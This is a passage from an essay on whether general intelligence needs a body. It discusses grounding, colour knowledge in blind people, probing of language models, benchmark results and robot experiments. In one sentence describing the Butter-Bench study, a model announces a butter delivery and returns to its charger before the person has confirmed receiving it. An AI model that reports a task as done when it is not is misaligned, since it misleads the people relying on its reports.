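Next-word prediction doesn't obviously meet the second condition, since the model is wrong only when it predicts the wrong word. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely on later training on human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true. This training favours internal states that help the model get facts right, so a false answer now counts as a failure to match the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the final version of the paper, still concludes that language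 models can meet both conditions without a body or any other source of data.

On the same account, some systems that have cameras or bodies still lack grounding. CLIP, a 2021 model, learned to match images with captions, but nothing in its training rewarded it for representing the world correctly. SayCan, a 2022 system, used a language model to break instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The language model never learned from whether the robot succeeded, so connecting it to a robot did not change what its words referred to. In a 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that newer robot models from Google and the company Physical Intelligence learn from images and actions together, so some of their internal states may represent the world in the way grounding requires.

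Human feedback is a weak point. The people who rank answers reward what they believe, so if they all share a mistake about uranium, training will favour the mistake. The model's internal states may then have been selected for tracking opinions about uranium rather than uranium itself. A defender could reply that students also learn from fallible teachers, and we don't conclude that they are thinking only about the teachers. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but says the problem is still unsolved.

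The conditions may also be easy to satisfy. In a comment on the 2026 summary, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from an industrial controller, which engineers also tune until its internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the comparison, because they do not claim that meeting their two conditions amounts to understanding. A neuron can represent edges, for example, without understanding them. If they are right, a model's word "uranium" can be about uranium, but that does not settle whether the model understands the word.

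Harnad is unpersuaded even about reference. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, he agrees that people learn most words through other words, but argues that this works only for someone who has already learned enough words directly. We can learn about uranium from a book because we have handled metal and felt heat and weight. A language model has learned no words directly, so it can still only relate words to other words.

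The disagreement is about whether each learner must learn some words directly through the senses, or whether it is enough that someone in the chain did. An anonymous correspondent suggested to Harnad that blind people may be a counterexample, because they know a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them. Harnad replied that blind people understand what they hear by relating it to their own experience through other senses. Researchers can study such cases by measuring what people know about a sense they have never had.

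### What people born blind know about appearance

Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults (20 and 35 people) in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019). Participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked out the animal whose shape differed from the others. Blind and sighted participants agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour.

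This exception is surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that blind people mostly inferred appearance from what kind of animal something is and where it lives. A blind person who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur without being told. Colour is harder to infer this way, since knowing that polar bears are bears would suggest that they are brown.

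A follow-up by Kim and colleagues, *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), separated knowledge of particular objects' colours from an understanding of how colour works. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations and made similar inferences about the colours of invented objects. So the blind participants had a good understanding of how colour works, even where they didn't know the colours of particular objects.

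People might pick up some of this knowledge from the statistics of language, without having to reason it out. Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan responded to the animal study in *Distributional Semantics as a Source of Visual Knowledge* (2019). They measured how similar the contexts are in which different animal names appear in text, and found that these similarities helped predict people's judgements of the animals' appearance. Kim and her co-authors replied that both people and programs would still need to make inferences. On either account, people can learn a great deal about how things look without seeing them.

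None of this shows that language can replace every sense. Blind people have touched fur, held a bird's wing and felt the difference between near and far, and they can use these experiences to understand shape and texture, as Harnad expects. Colour is a better test because touch and hearing provide almost no access to it. People born blind understand the structure of colour and much of the theory, and a reader of enough text would encounter the facts they are missing. But they learned language with the help of several other senses, so we have to look at text-trained models to find out what language can provide by itself.

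### Reading colour out of a language model

While a language model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, which changes as the text passes through the model's layers. Researchers study these internal states with a *probe*, a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from the list. To look for latitude, for instance, they might run the names of many cities through the model and collect the list h for each. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that the prediction

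$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

comes as close as possible to each city's true latitude. Finally, they test the probe on cities that it didn't train on. If it places them accurately, the model's internal states contain information about latitude, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Probing has two well-known weaknesses. A complicated probe can learn the answer from its training examples instead of reading it from the model, so researchers compare it with a probe on an untrained network. The model also may not use the information a probe finds. To test this, researchers can change the model's internal state and see whether its output changes accordingly.

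In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether models trained only on text capture how similar colours look to people. They used data in which 51 American English speakers had named 330 coloured chips, and located each colour term in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. They then compared the distances between terms in CIELAB with those in the models, and also tried to map one space onto the other. Both methods found a significant correspondence. Models that had never received an image placed "red" nearer to "orange" than to "green". The match was better for warm colours than cool ones, and part of the difference depended on how English speakers use colour words, for example in fixed phrases, so the models had learned patterns of usage that only partly reflect how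 colours look.

Qihui Xu and colleagues made a broader comparison in a 2025 paper in Nature Human Behaviour, *Large Language Models without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts*. They used existing ratings of about 4,442 words from two collections, one rated by 829 people and the other by 3,500. Some ratings covered features such as how pleasant or abstract a word is. Others covered how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or by moving parts of the body such as the hands or mouth. They gave the same rating tasks to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images. The models agreed with people most on features unrelated to sensation or movement, less on the senses and least on movement. The models that had learned from images did better on features related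 to vision.

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its access to images, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of vision, although the improvement in visual features makes vision a more plausible explanation. Xu and colleagues also asked the models for ratings instead of probing their internal states. A model could contain information about how people use their hands and still give inaccurate ratings.

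The pattern makes sense given what people write down, since they often mention colours but seldom describe which muscles they use to open a jar. This gives some support to the moderate body claim, that language alone leaves out some of what a body provides, and suggests that it leaves out more about movement than about vision. However, the models are from 2023 or earlier, and their results do not establish a limit on what text can teach.

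### Game boards and maps

Colour words are common in text, often alongside comparisons, so a skeptic may suspect that models pick up only patterns in speech. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a more controlled case in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a small network, called Othello-GPT, on about 20 million randomly generated games of the board game Othello. They gave it each game as a list of moves, without a board or the rules, and its only task was to predict a legal next move.

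A probe could nevertheless read from the network's internal state whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the internal state as if a disc had changed colour, and the network's predictions mostly changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This shows that the network used its representation of the board to predict moves.

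In The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel objects that the result may not apply to ordinary language. The list of moves in Othello determines the board exactly, whereas a description of a kitchen always leaves some details out. He also cites evidence that the network relied partly on rules of thumb that fail in some games, such as treating square B4 as empty if B4 did not appear before A4 in the list of moves. A network could combine many such rules and appear to understand the game.

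Later tests support both sides. Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), and all seven recovered the layout of the board, with accuracy of up to 99%. But in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues examined what such networks carry over to new tasks and found that they tended to treat two different boards as alike when the same next moves were legal on both. We should expect this from training that rewards only the prediction of moves, because the network learns as much about the board as its task requires, which may be much less than a player knows.

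In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of geography and history in general language models. They ran the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures and works of art through Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to recover coordinates and dates. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model accounted for about 90% of the variation in location. They also found individual units whose activity followed latitude, longitude or date.

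The strongest reason for caution is that much simpler methods can recover a rough map. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the locations of large American cities from how their names occurred in newspapers, which tend to mention nearby cities in similar contexts. Finding a map in a language model with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything beyond these patterns. But the result also suggests that Chicago's location affects how people write about it, which is Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition for grounding.

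Researchers can also test whether a model can apply its spatial words to a new situation. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who drew small grid worlds out of text characters and gave GPT-3 a few examples of what "left" or "north" meant in them. GPT-3 generalised to grids it had not seen, even when the whole world had been rotated, which memorised facts about where cities are would not help it do.

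### Whether text and images lead to the same structure

If text contains information about the world, models trained on text and models trained on pictures should represent some things in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argue that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data, whether the data are words or images. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

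The main test by Huh and colleagues used about 1,000 captioned images. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented as most similar, and the ten other captions that a language model represented as most similar to the image's caption. The score is the share of the ten that appear on both lists, so two matches give 0.2. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores, but the highest was only about 0.16. That is well above the 0.01 (10/1,000) expected by chance, but it still means that more than four-fifths of the neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues were unsure whether this counted as strong or weak alignment.

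In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić re-examined the measurements and found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. That still supports a weaker hypothesis, that text and images lead models to group things similarly but not to form one complete picture of reality. Grouping a photograph of a horse with other animals is also much easier than representing how a horse differs from a mule.

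Even a perfect match would not determine what the representations refer to. Anders Søgaard has suggested that matching a language model's vectors for words with a vision model's vectors for objects could help solve the grounding problem. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) disputes this. One reason for doubt, which Coelho Mollo and Millière also give, is that structural matches are easy to find. Suppose a learner knows only which colours are similar. If we reflected the labels on a wheel of evenly spaced hues so that "red" and "green" swapped places, every label would keep the same neighbours, so the learner could not work out from similarity alone which label belongs to ripe tomatoes.

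Actual text rules out many such swaps by linking "red" to tomatoes, blood and fire engines. The full structure of human colour vision is also less symmetrical than an evenly spaced wheel. But these links and asymmetries are still relations between representations, so they narrow down the possible references without explaining why any representation refers to something outside the model. Explaining that requires something like the causal history that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, or the direct experience that Harnad demands.

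### Structure, recognition and experience

Someone who understands the word "red" can usually draw conclusions from it, recognise red things and recall what red looks like. People born blind can draw the conclusions without being able to do the other two. They can infer that a white shirt washed with a red sock may turn pink, and we would not say they fail to understand a sentence saying so. If a language model recovers the structure of colour from text, that is good evidence that it has this inferential kind of understanding, particularly if it can use the structure in new situations. It is not evidence that the model could recognise a tomato or that it experiences anything.

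However, recognition may not require much more. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that Merullo and colleagues (2023) connected a vision model to a language model by training only a linear map between their internal states, and that this was often enough to produce accurate captions. Such a simple connection should not have worked so well if the language model had learned nothing about how visible things relate to each other. The language model had learned about the world from text, though it still needed input from the vision model to describe a picture.

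Richard Held and colleagues tested five children and teenagers in India soon after surgery gave them useful sight for the first time (*The Newly Sighted Fail to Match Seen with Felt*, 2011). They could not reliably pick out by sight an object they had just felt, but those who were tested again improved greatly, in one case within days. They could not infer how a shape would look from how it felt, but they needed only a little visual experience to connect the two.

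For general intelligence, a machine would also need to *experience* red only if the experience affected some of the tasks it has to learn. A machine that could sort ripe tomatoes, mix paint and advise on traffic lights would meet the requirement for colour even if it experienced nothing. For colour, then, the body claim would require only a camera, which engineers could add after most of the learning. A camera is a less plausible solution for the motor features in the study by Xu and colleagues, because a photograph can show a hand on the lid of a jar but not how hard the hand has to turn.

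## What models trained on text can and cannot do

A machine that learned only from text would be the best test of the claim that general intelligence requires a body, but few of the leading systems of 2026 learned that way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models all accept images as well as text, and their developers train them further by trial and error. If one of them answers a physics question correctly, the ability might come from text, images, or rewards for solving thousands of similar problems.

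The label "text-only" on a benchmark score can be confusing because it describes the questions, not the model's training data. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-written questions from many academic fields. Some include pictures, so researchers often report a separate score for the text-only questions. A model trained on billions of photographs can take the text-only part, and its score there does not measure what can be learned from text alone.

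### The strongest text-trained models

The Chinese company DeepSeek's models come closest to a clean test of what training on text alone can achieve. Its text-trained reasoning model R1 attracted wide attention in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two successors, the large V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. DeepSeek says it is still working on images and other media, which implies that both models learned from text alone. V4-Pro learned from 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

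DeepSeek tested V4-Pro before any reward training, when it had only learned to predict text. Given a few worked examples, it correctly answered 90.1% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to medicine, and 92.6% of a set of school arithmetic problems. It scored 64.5% on harder competition problems. Some of this may be recall, since exam questions circulate widely online, but these results isolate the effect of text prediction better than any others from a recent large model.

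The finished model had more training, in which DeepSeek used rewards to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and digital tools, and then trained one model to imitate them all. The table uses DeepSeek's own tests to compare it with the best of three closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

| Test | Content | V4-Pro | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
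| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90.1% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| HMMT, February 2026 | Competition mathematics | 95.2% | 97.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| Apex | Harder competition mathematics | 38.3% | 60.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 37.7% | 44.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 57.9% | 75.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Work in a computer's command line | 67.9% | 75.1% (GPT-5.4) |
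| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 3,206 | 3,168 (GPT-5.4) |

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. The model's strength in mathematics depends heavily on writing out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which reward training encourages. In the mode that skips this step, its score on the HMMT mathematics competition falls from 95.2% to 31.7%.

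The lack of images is not a good explanation for the remaining gap, because the companies also differ in computing power, data and training methods. One of the widest gaps is also in recalling short facts, where images should help least. Model size seems to matter more there. V4-Flash trained on almost as much text as V4-Pro but has less than a fifth as many parameters, and it scored only 34.1% on the same factual questions.

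The leaders have moved on since then. The Chinese news site IT之家 publishes a weekly ranking from Arena, a platform where people compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from 30 November, the updated V4.1 Flash had 1,659 points for building web pages and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 1,822. On the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer DeepSeek's page in about 28% of direct comparisons:

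$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(1822-1659)/400}} \approx 0.28$$

However, V4.1 Flash is a small, cheap model, and votes reflect taste as well as ability. Given DeepSeek's plans, the model may also no longer be trained only on text. If every strong developer adds images to its training data, there will be fewer clean tests of what text alone can achieve.

### Why predicting text might require knowledge of the world

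The best-known explanation of how a model can learn subjects such as medicine by predicting the next word is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Gwern measures a model's loss, or error, in bits per character, using base-2 logarithms, so a character to which the model gave a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit.

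A model that guesses at random among 256 characters has a prediction error of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is can reduce the error to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist can reduce it to 3 or 4. The error falls below 3 bits once the model learns that "Washington" often appears near "Jefferson". At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits.

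By this stage the model has used up the easy improvements. Most of the remaining error comes from passages where the next word depends on how the world works, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts, or whether someone who died ten sentences earlier can answer a question. Gwern argues that a model can't predict all these passages by memorising them. Storing thousands of sums may take no more space than representing addition, but the internet contains far more sums than that, and at some point the most compact way to predict them is to add. He concludes that a model that predicted every text as well as a person does must have a person's understanding, and that it could at least replace people in any job that consists of writing text.

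This describes what a model would have to learn to reach a very low error, but not whether training will get it there. In an example from Gwern, a pronoun has to match a woman's name. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random adds 1 bit of error over a 73-character sentence, or about 0.014 bits per character. Most sentences contain no such choice, so the average increase over a large collection of text is much smaller. The knowledge that seems most like intelligence therefore has very little effect on the error that training is meant to reduce.

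Gwern had never been convinced in the abstract that models could learn to reason from text. He worried that learning from such faint signals might require more text than exists, or that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever reasoning about them. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples without being trained to. V4-Pro's results before reward training are further evidence that these fears were exaggerated, at least for subjects people write about at length.

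Another limit, which matters more for the body claim, is that knowledge reduces a model's prediction error only if it affects what people write. If no sentence depends on exactly how hard a hand must grip the lid of a jar, a model that knows this will predict text no better than one that doesn't, so training cannot favour the model that knows. This is a reason to expect text-trained models to be good at law but bad at physical tasks such as opening jars. It fits the ratings study by Xu and colleagues, in which models differed most from human judgements on how strongly words are associated with movement.

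Two models could also have the same average error after learning different things. One could have reduced its error by memorising more surnames and the other by reasoning better about causes. Measuring how well a model predicts text is therefore no substitute for testing what it can do.

### Two fast records

FrontierMath is the research institute Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it released a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on these problems in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI gave the figure as 98% when it announced the model.

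The two scores come from different sets of problems, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best model of 2025 got none of those right, its score on the sound problems would have been under 9% (5/0.58).

Success in mathematics is also the weakest evidence against the view that intelligence requires a body, since mathematics is the subject that best suits David Chalmers's "pure thinker". The result is harder to reconcile with a strong reading of George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's work on metaphor. If abstract concepts had to grow out of each learner's bodily experience, a system without a body should struggle with research-level mathematics.

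ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a better test of learning. A model has to explore unfamiliar games, work out their rules and goals, and plan its moves without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve every game in it. The best model at its release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

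In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, which differ because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember from one move to the next. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long histories, using features OpenAI designed. The 62.7% is the fairer comparison with the 0.50% from March, because the Standard harness treats all companies' models alike.

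The harness mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had already found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history.

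Astra's results with the Provider Adapter have some bearing on the claim that general intelligence requires a body. Fellous and colleagues require an embodied system to have an identity that persists over time, and part of the adapter's benefit was continuity from one move to the next, which software supplied without a body. Rodney Brooks wanted robots to manage without a stored description of the world, but ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as compact logical rules in its own shorthand. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

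Astra is not a text-trained model, so its score is not evidence of what training on text alone can achieve. It does show that a system can learn how a new environment behaves by acting in it, without having had a body first. But the environments were small games that pause until the player's next move, whereas physical objects can keep moving while a system decides what to do.

### Language models in charge of robots

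In 2020, Gwern conceded that GPT-3 could not steer a robot. Later models can, to a degree, and some tests now include human scores for comparison.

One way to test physical understanding without a robot is to ask a model questions about pictures and videos of physical scenes. Physical AI Bench does this for robotics, driving, space, time and physics. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), Cosmos-Reason2-32B, which Nvidia built for physical reasoning, had the highest score of 25 models in June, at 70.8 out of 100. This score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. Answering questions about a kitchen is also easier than crossing it, because a model that misjudges a distance in a question does not have to recover from the mistake.

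*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a real robot at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The small wheeled robot had a camera, a laser scanner and its own software for mapping and avoiding obstacles. The model only had to choose high-level actions, such as driving forward, turning, taking a photograph, going to a point on the map or sending someone a message. Its job was to fetch butter for a person in another room. Each model attempted five smaller tasks that made up this errand, and then the complete errand, five times each. For comparison, three people operated the same robot through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

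The human participants completed 95% of the tasks on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. With only 30 runs per model, the order of the top few could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the models and the humans is too large to be.

Some of the failures were spatial. When the robot had to cross the building in stages of at most four metres, the models tended to choose points along a straight line to the target, even when a wall was in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of its five attempts at this task, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because repeated failures had let the robot drift round the corner. In another run, while trying to inspect some packages, the model turned too far, overcorrected twice, lost track of where it was and gave up.

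Other failures had little to do with space. In one task, the person had moved from the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this and ask where they had gone. The models always failed this task, and the human operators always succeeded. In another, the robot had to wait until the person confirmed taking the butter. Grok 4 instead announced the delivery and was back at its charger six seconds later. The models passed this task in 10% of runs and the human operators in 67%.

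These results are surprising because the models learned from so much text, and stories and etiquette guides often describe people waiting for an answer. The models could probably have explained why a waiter should not leave before the customer takes the plate. They may have had the knowledge but not applied it while choosing the robot's actions. If so, a better harness might help as much as a body.

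Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had adapted for reasoning about physical tasks, did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in this test, with a completion rate of only 27%. Sharrock and colleagues suspect from its speed that Google built it on a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra training.

All the models in Butter-Bench date from 2025, and a year makes a large difference in this field. Anthropic has measured such a difference with a robot dog. In August 2025 it divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team that could use Claude finished its tasks in about half the time the other needed. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the job on its own and got stuck connecting to the robot.

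In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human teammates. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it had taken 361. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, so the gain came from more general training.

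Still, these tasks are mostly programming, and included connecting to the camera and laser scanner, tracking the dog's position and detecting the ball. Opus 4.7 could not get the dog to fetch the ball. Its program could move the dog behind the ball and knock it roughly towards the starting point, but could not control where the ball went. The novices who tried to program the dog to do this also failed, although a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded. People using a handheld controller could nudge the ball home after some practice, because they saw it drift off course and adjusted the next push. Ilie and colleagues did not test low-level control, such as how the dog should move its legs to stay upright.

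### Moravec's paradox

One system can solve research-level mathematics while a closely related one cannot push a beach ball home. This contrast fits Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained that this was because animals have been evolving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Perception and movement feel easy to us because our brains are so good at them, and we notice the effort only in abstract reasoning.

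The broad pattern still holds, but with important exceptions. Vision is an ancient ability, yet a language model can now take existing software and, in a few minutes, write a program that detects a ball in a camera image. In the spring of 2026, models did very badly at ARC-AGI-3, which involves abstract puzzles and no physical skill. In Butter-Bench, the tasks with the worst results required a robot to notice that someone was missing and to wait for an answer, neither of which depends on balance or grip.

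A different explanation, which fits some of these exceptions better, is that machines may do best at tasks for which people have recorded many examples or a computer can easily check the answers. Text and photographs are plentiful, and a program can mark many mathematics problems. On this view, vision became easy for machines, even though it evolved long ago, because people put billions of pictures online, while movement has stayed difficult because people don't upload records of it in the same way.

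The two explanations have different consequences for the claim that general intelligence requires a body. If a skill is hard because it evolved long ago, engineers might need something like the long history of bodies that produced it. If it is hard because data is scarce, they could record more movement or generate it in a simulator, and the machine that learns from this data need not have moved itself. Robots are already improving in some jobs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This success does not show which explanation is right, because sorting parts on a production line is much more predictable than fetching things in a stranger's home. But it does make it harder to treat physical work as a single barrier.

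### Which versions of the body claim survive

A machine can reach expert level in a wide range of intellectual subjects without its own body. V4-Pro is an example, and would still be one if it were a year behind the leading models instead of a few months. Someone who thinks a body is necessary could count V4-Pro as embodied under Paolo and colleagues' broad definition, because part of its reward training took place in digital workspaces where it ran commands and received the results. That argument doesn't apply to its scores in law, medicine and arithmetic from before it had acted on anything.

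People with bodies wrote the text that models are trained on, which may be why prediction works so well. A defender can also point this out, but would then be conceding that one learner can benefit from another's bodily experience, which contradicts the strong version of the claim.

George Hotz's version, which defines general intelligence by human jobs, still stands for now because no model in these tests could work as a waiter. Bakshi's moderate claim, that language training cannot provide some of the structures that a body does, also still stands, although the robot experiments do little to support it. The models that failed at Butter-Bench had learned from images as well as text, and they may have failed because they lacked bodily experience, had too little training on household errands, or ran in a poor harness. Rerunning the test with models from late 2026 would help to distinguish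 these explanations. If a model with no robot training came close to the human score of 95%, errands of this kind would no longer be evidence that general intelligence requires a body.

The results provide almost no evidence for or against the claim about motor skill. In both robot studies, the machine's own software handled balance and motor control, so neither study tested whether a model could learn those from text. The failure with the beach ball suggests that even with that software, a model has difficulty correcting a movement while it is happening.

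## Whether learning requires acting on the world

The people who steered Anthropic's robot dog by hand learned from the results of their own actions, while a language model learns most of what it knows by reading about what other people did. George Hotz claims that a system that learns this way cannot become generally intelligent, because general intelligence requires learning from the consequences of one's own actions.

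Coding agents act without bodies. So even if learning requires action, it might not require a body, and evidence that a machine can learn without a body is not evidence that it can learn by reading alone.

### Sutton's case against language models

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He thinks language models are a dead end, and he explained why in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025. His argument runs roughly as follows:

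1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and a goal makes some actions better than others.
2. Predicting text is not a goal in this sense, because a prediction changes nothing outside the model.
3. Without a goal there is "no ground truth" about what the model should have said.
4. So nothing that happens in ordinary use can correct the model, and it cannot keep learning as animals do.

Sutton also doubts that language models have a model of the world because, he says, they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. Someone who has memorised a baker's remarks might say "another ten minutes" at the right moment without being able to tell whether the cake is done.

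Predicting text and predicting events overlap more than this contrast suggests. When a chemist's notes record that a solution turned blue, a model that predicts the word "blue" has also predicted the outcome. Much of the text online, such as the output of computer programs, isn't something a person said. The two tasks differ when writers are mistaken or dishonest, or when they leave something out. For example, writers usually don't mention how much force it takes to open a jar.

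Premise 4 is about what happens after training. Once a company releases a model, its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed, so a failed prediction does not change them. Patel replied that models do adapt within a conversation. For example, a model may get halfway through a maths problem, write that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton still held that language models "will not be surprised by what happens next", meaning that an unexpected event does not change the models.

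Results since the interview favour Patel on this point. GPT-6 Astra must have changed its behaviour in response to unexpected results to work out the games in ARC-AGI-3, although it stored what it learned in notes rather than in its weights. Sutton's deeper worry is that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn what their particular clients like rather than what people like on average. Notes might be enough for a month of such work, but it is less clear that they could replace changes to the weights over several years.

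### Imitation as a starting point

Patel's other main reply is that imitation makes later trial and error possible. A learner that starts from random behaviour may never solve a hard problem, and so never receive a reward to learn from. One that has first read a million solutions will get some problems right, and rewards can then make those successes more frequent. On this view, text prediction need not supply a goal, because engineers can add one afterwards.

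Sutton conceded that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad. But he said that in practice it always has been, because researchers become attached to it and others overtake them with methods that learn from experience. He described this pattern in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He cited AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go without human games and surpassed AlphaGo, an earlier Go program that had learned from them.

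The pattern is a reason to expect that future systems will rely less on human data, but it is weaker evidence that a system that starts with human data cannot reach general intelligence first. AlphaZero also had advantages that are rare outside games. It could use the rules to work out exactly what each move would do and who had won, whereas a machine learning to practise law has nothing equivalent to train against.

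Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples to copy, and that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, not by being told the right action. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top. Patel replied by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it isn't poisonous, and no individual could work them all out. Young hunters have to copy their elders, perhaps with small adjustments, so the knowledge builds up over generations.

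Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". Imitation accounts for many of the differences between people and squirrels, though it may be small compared with everything an animal learns. Those differences matter most if the goal is a machine that can do what people do. The success of language models in law and mathematics also suggests that a machine can acquire much of what imitation adds without first having a squirrel's abilities, even if no animal could.

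### Rewards that come from consequences

Sutton has made a related argument about rewards with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to training in which a person rates a model's answer before anyone has acted on it, which they call *prejudgement*. They prefer a *grounded* reward, which measures what the answer led to. A cookery expert who approves a cake recipe is prejudging it, while someone who bakes the cake and reports how it tasted provides a grounded reward.

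They argue that prejudgement limits what the learner can achieve. If the expert does not recognise a better recipe, training discourages the model from suggesting it. They imagine training models to reason from the human thought of earlier periods. A model trained five thousand years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained three hundred years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these ideas by experimenting, and a model that only learned to agree with its teachers could not have done so.

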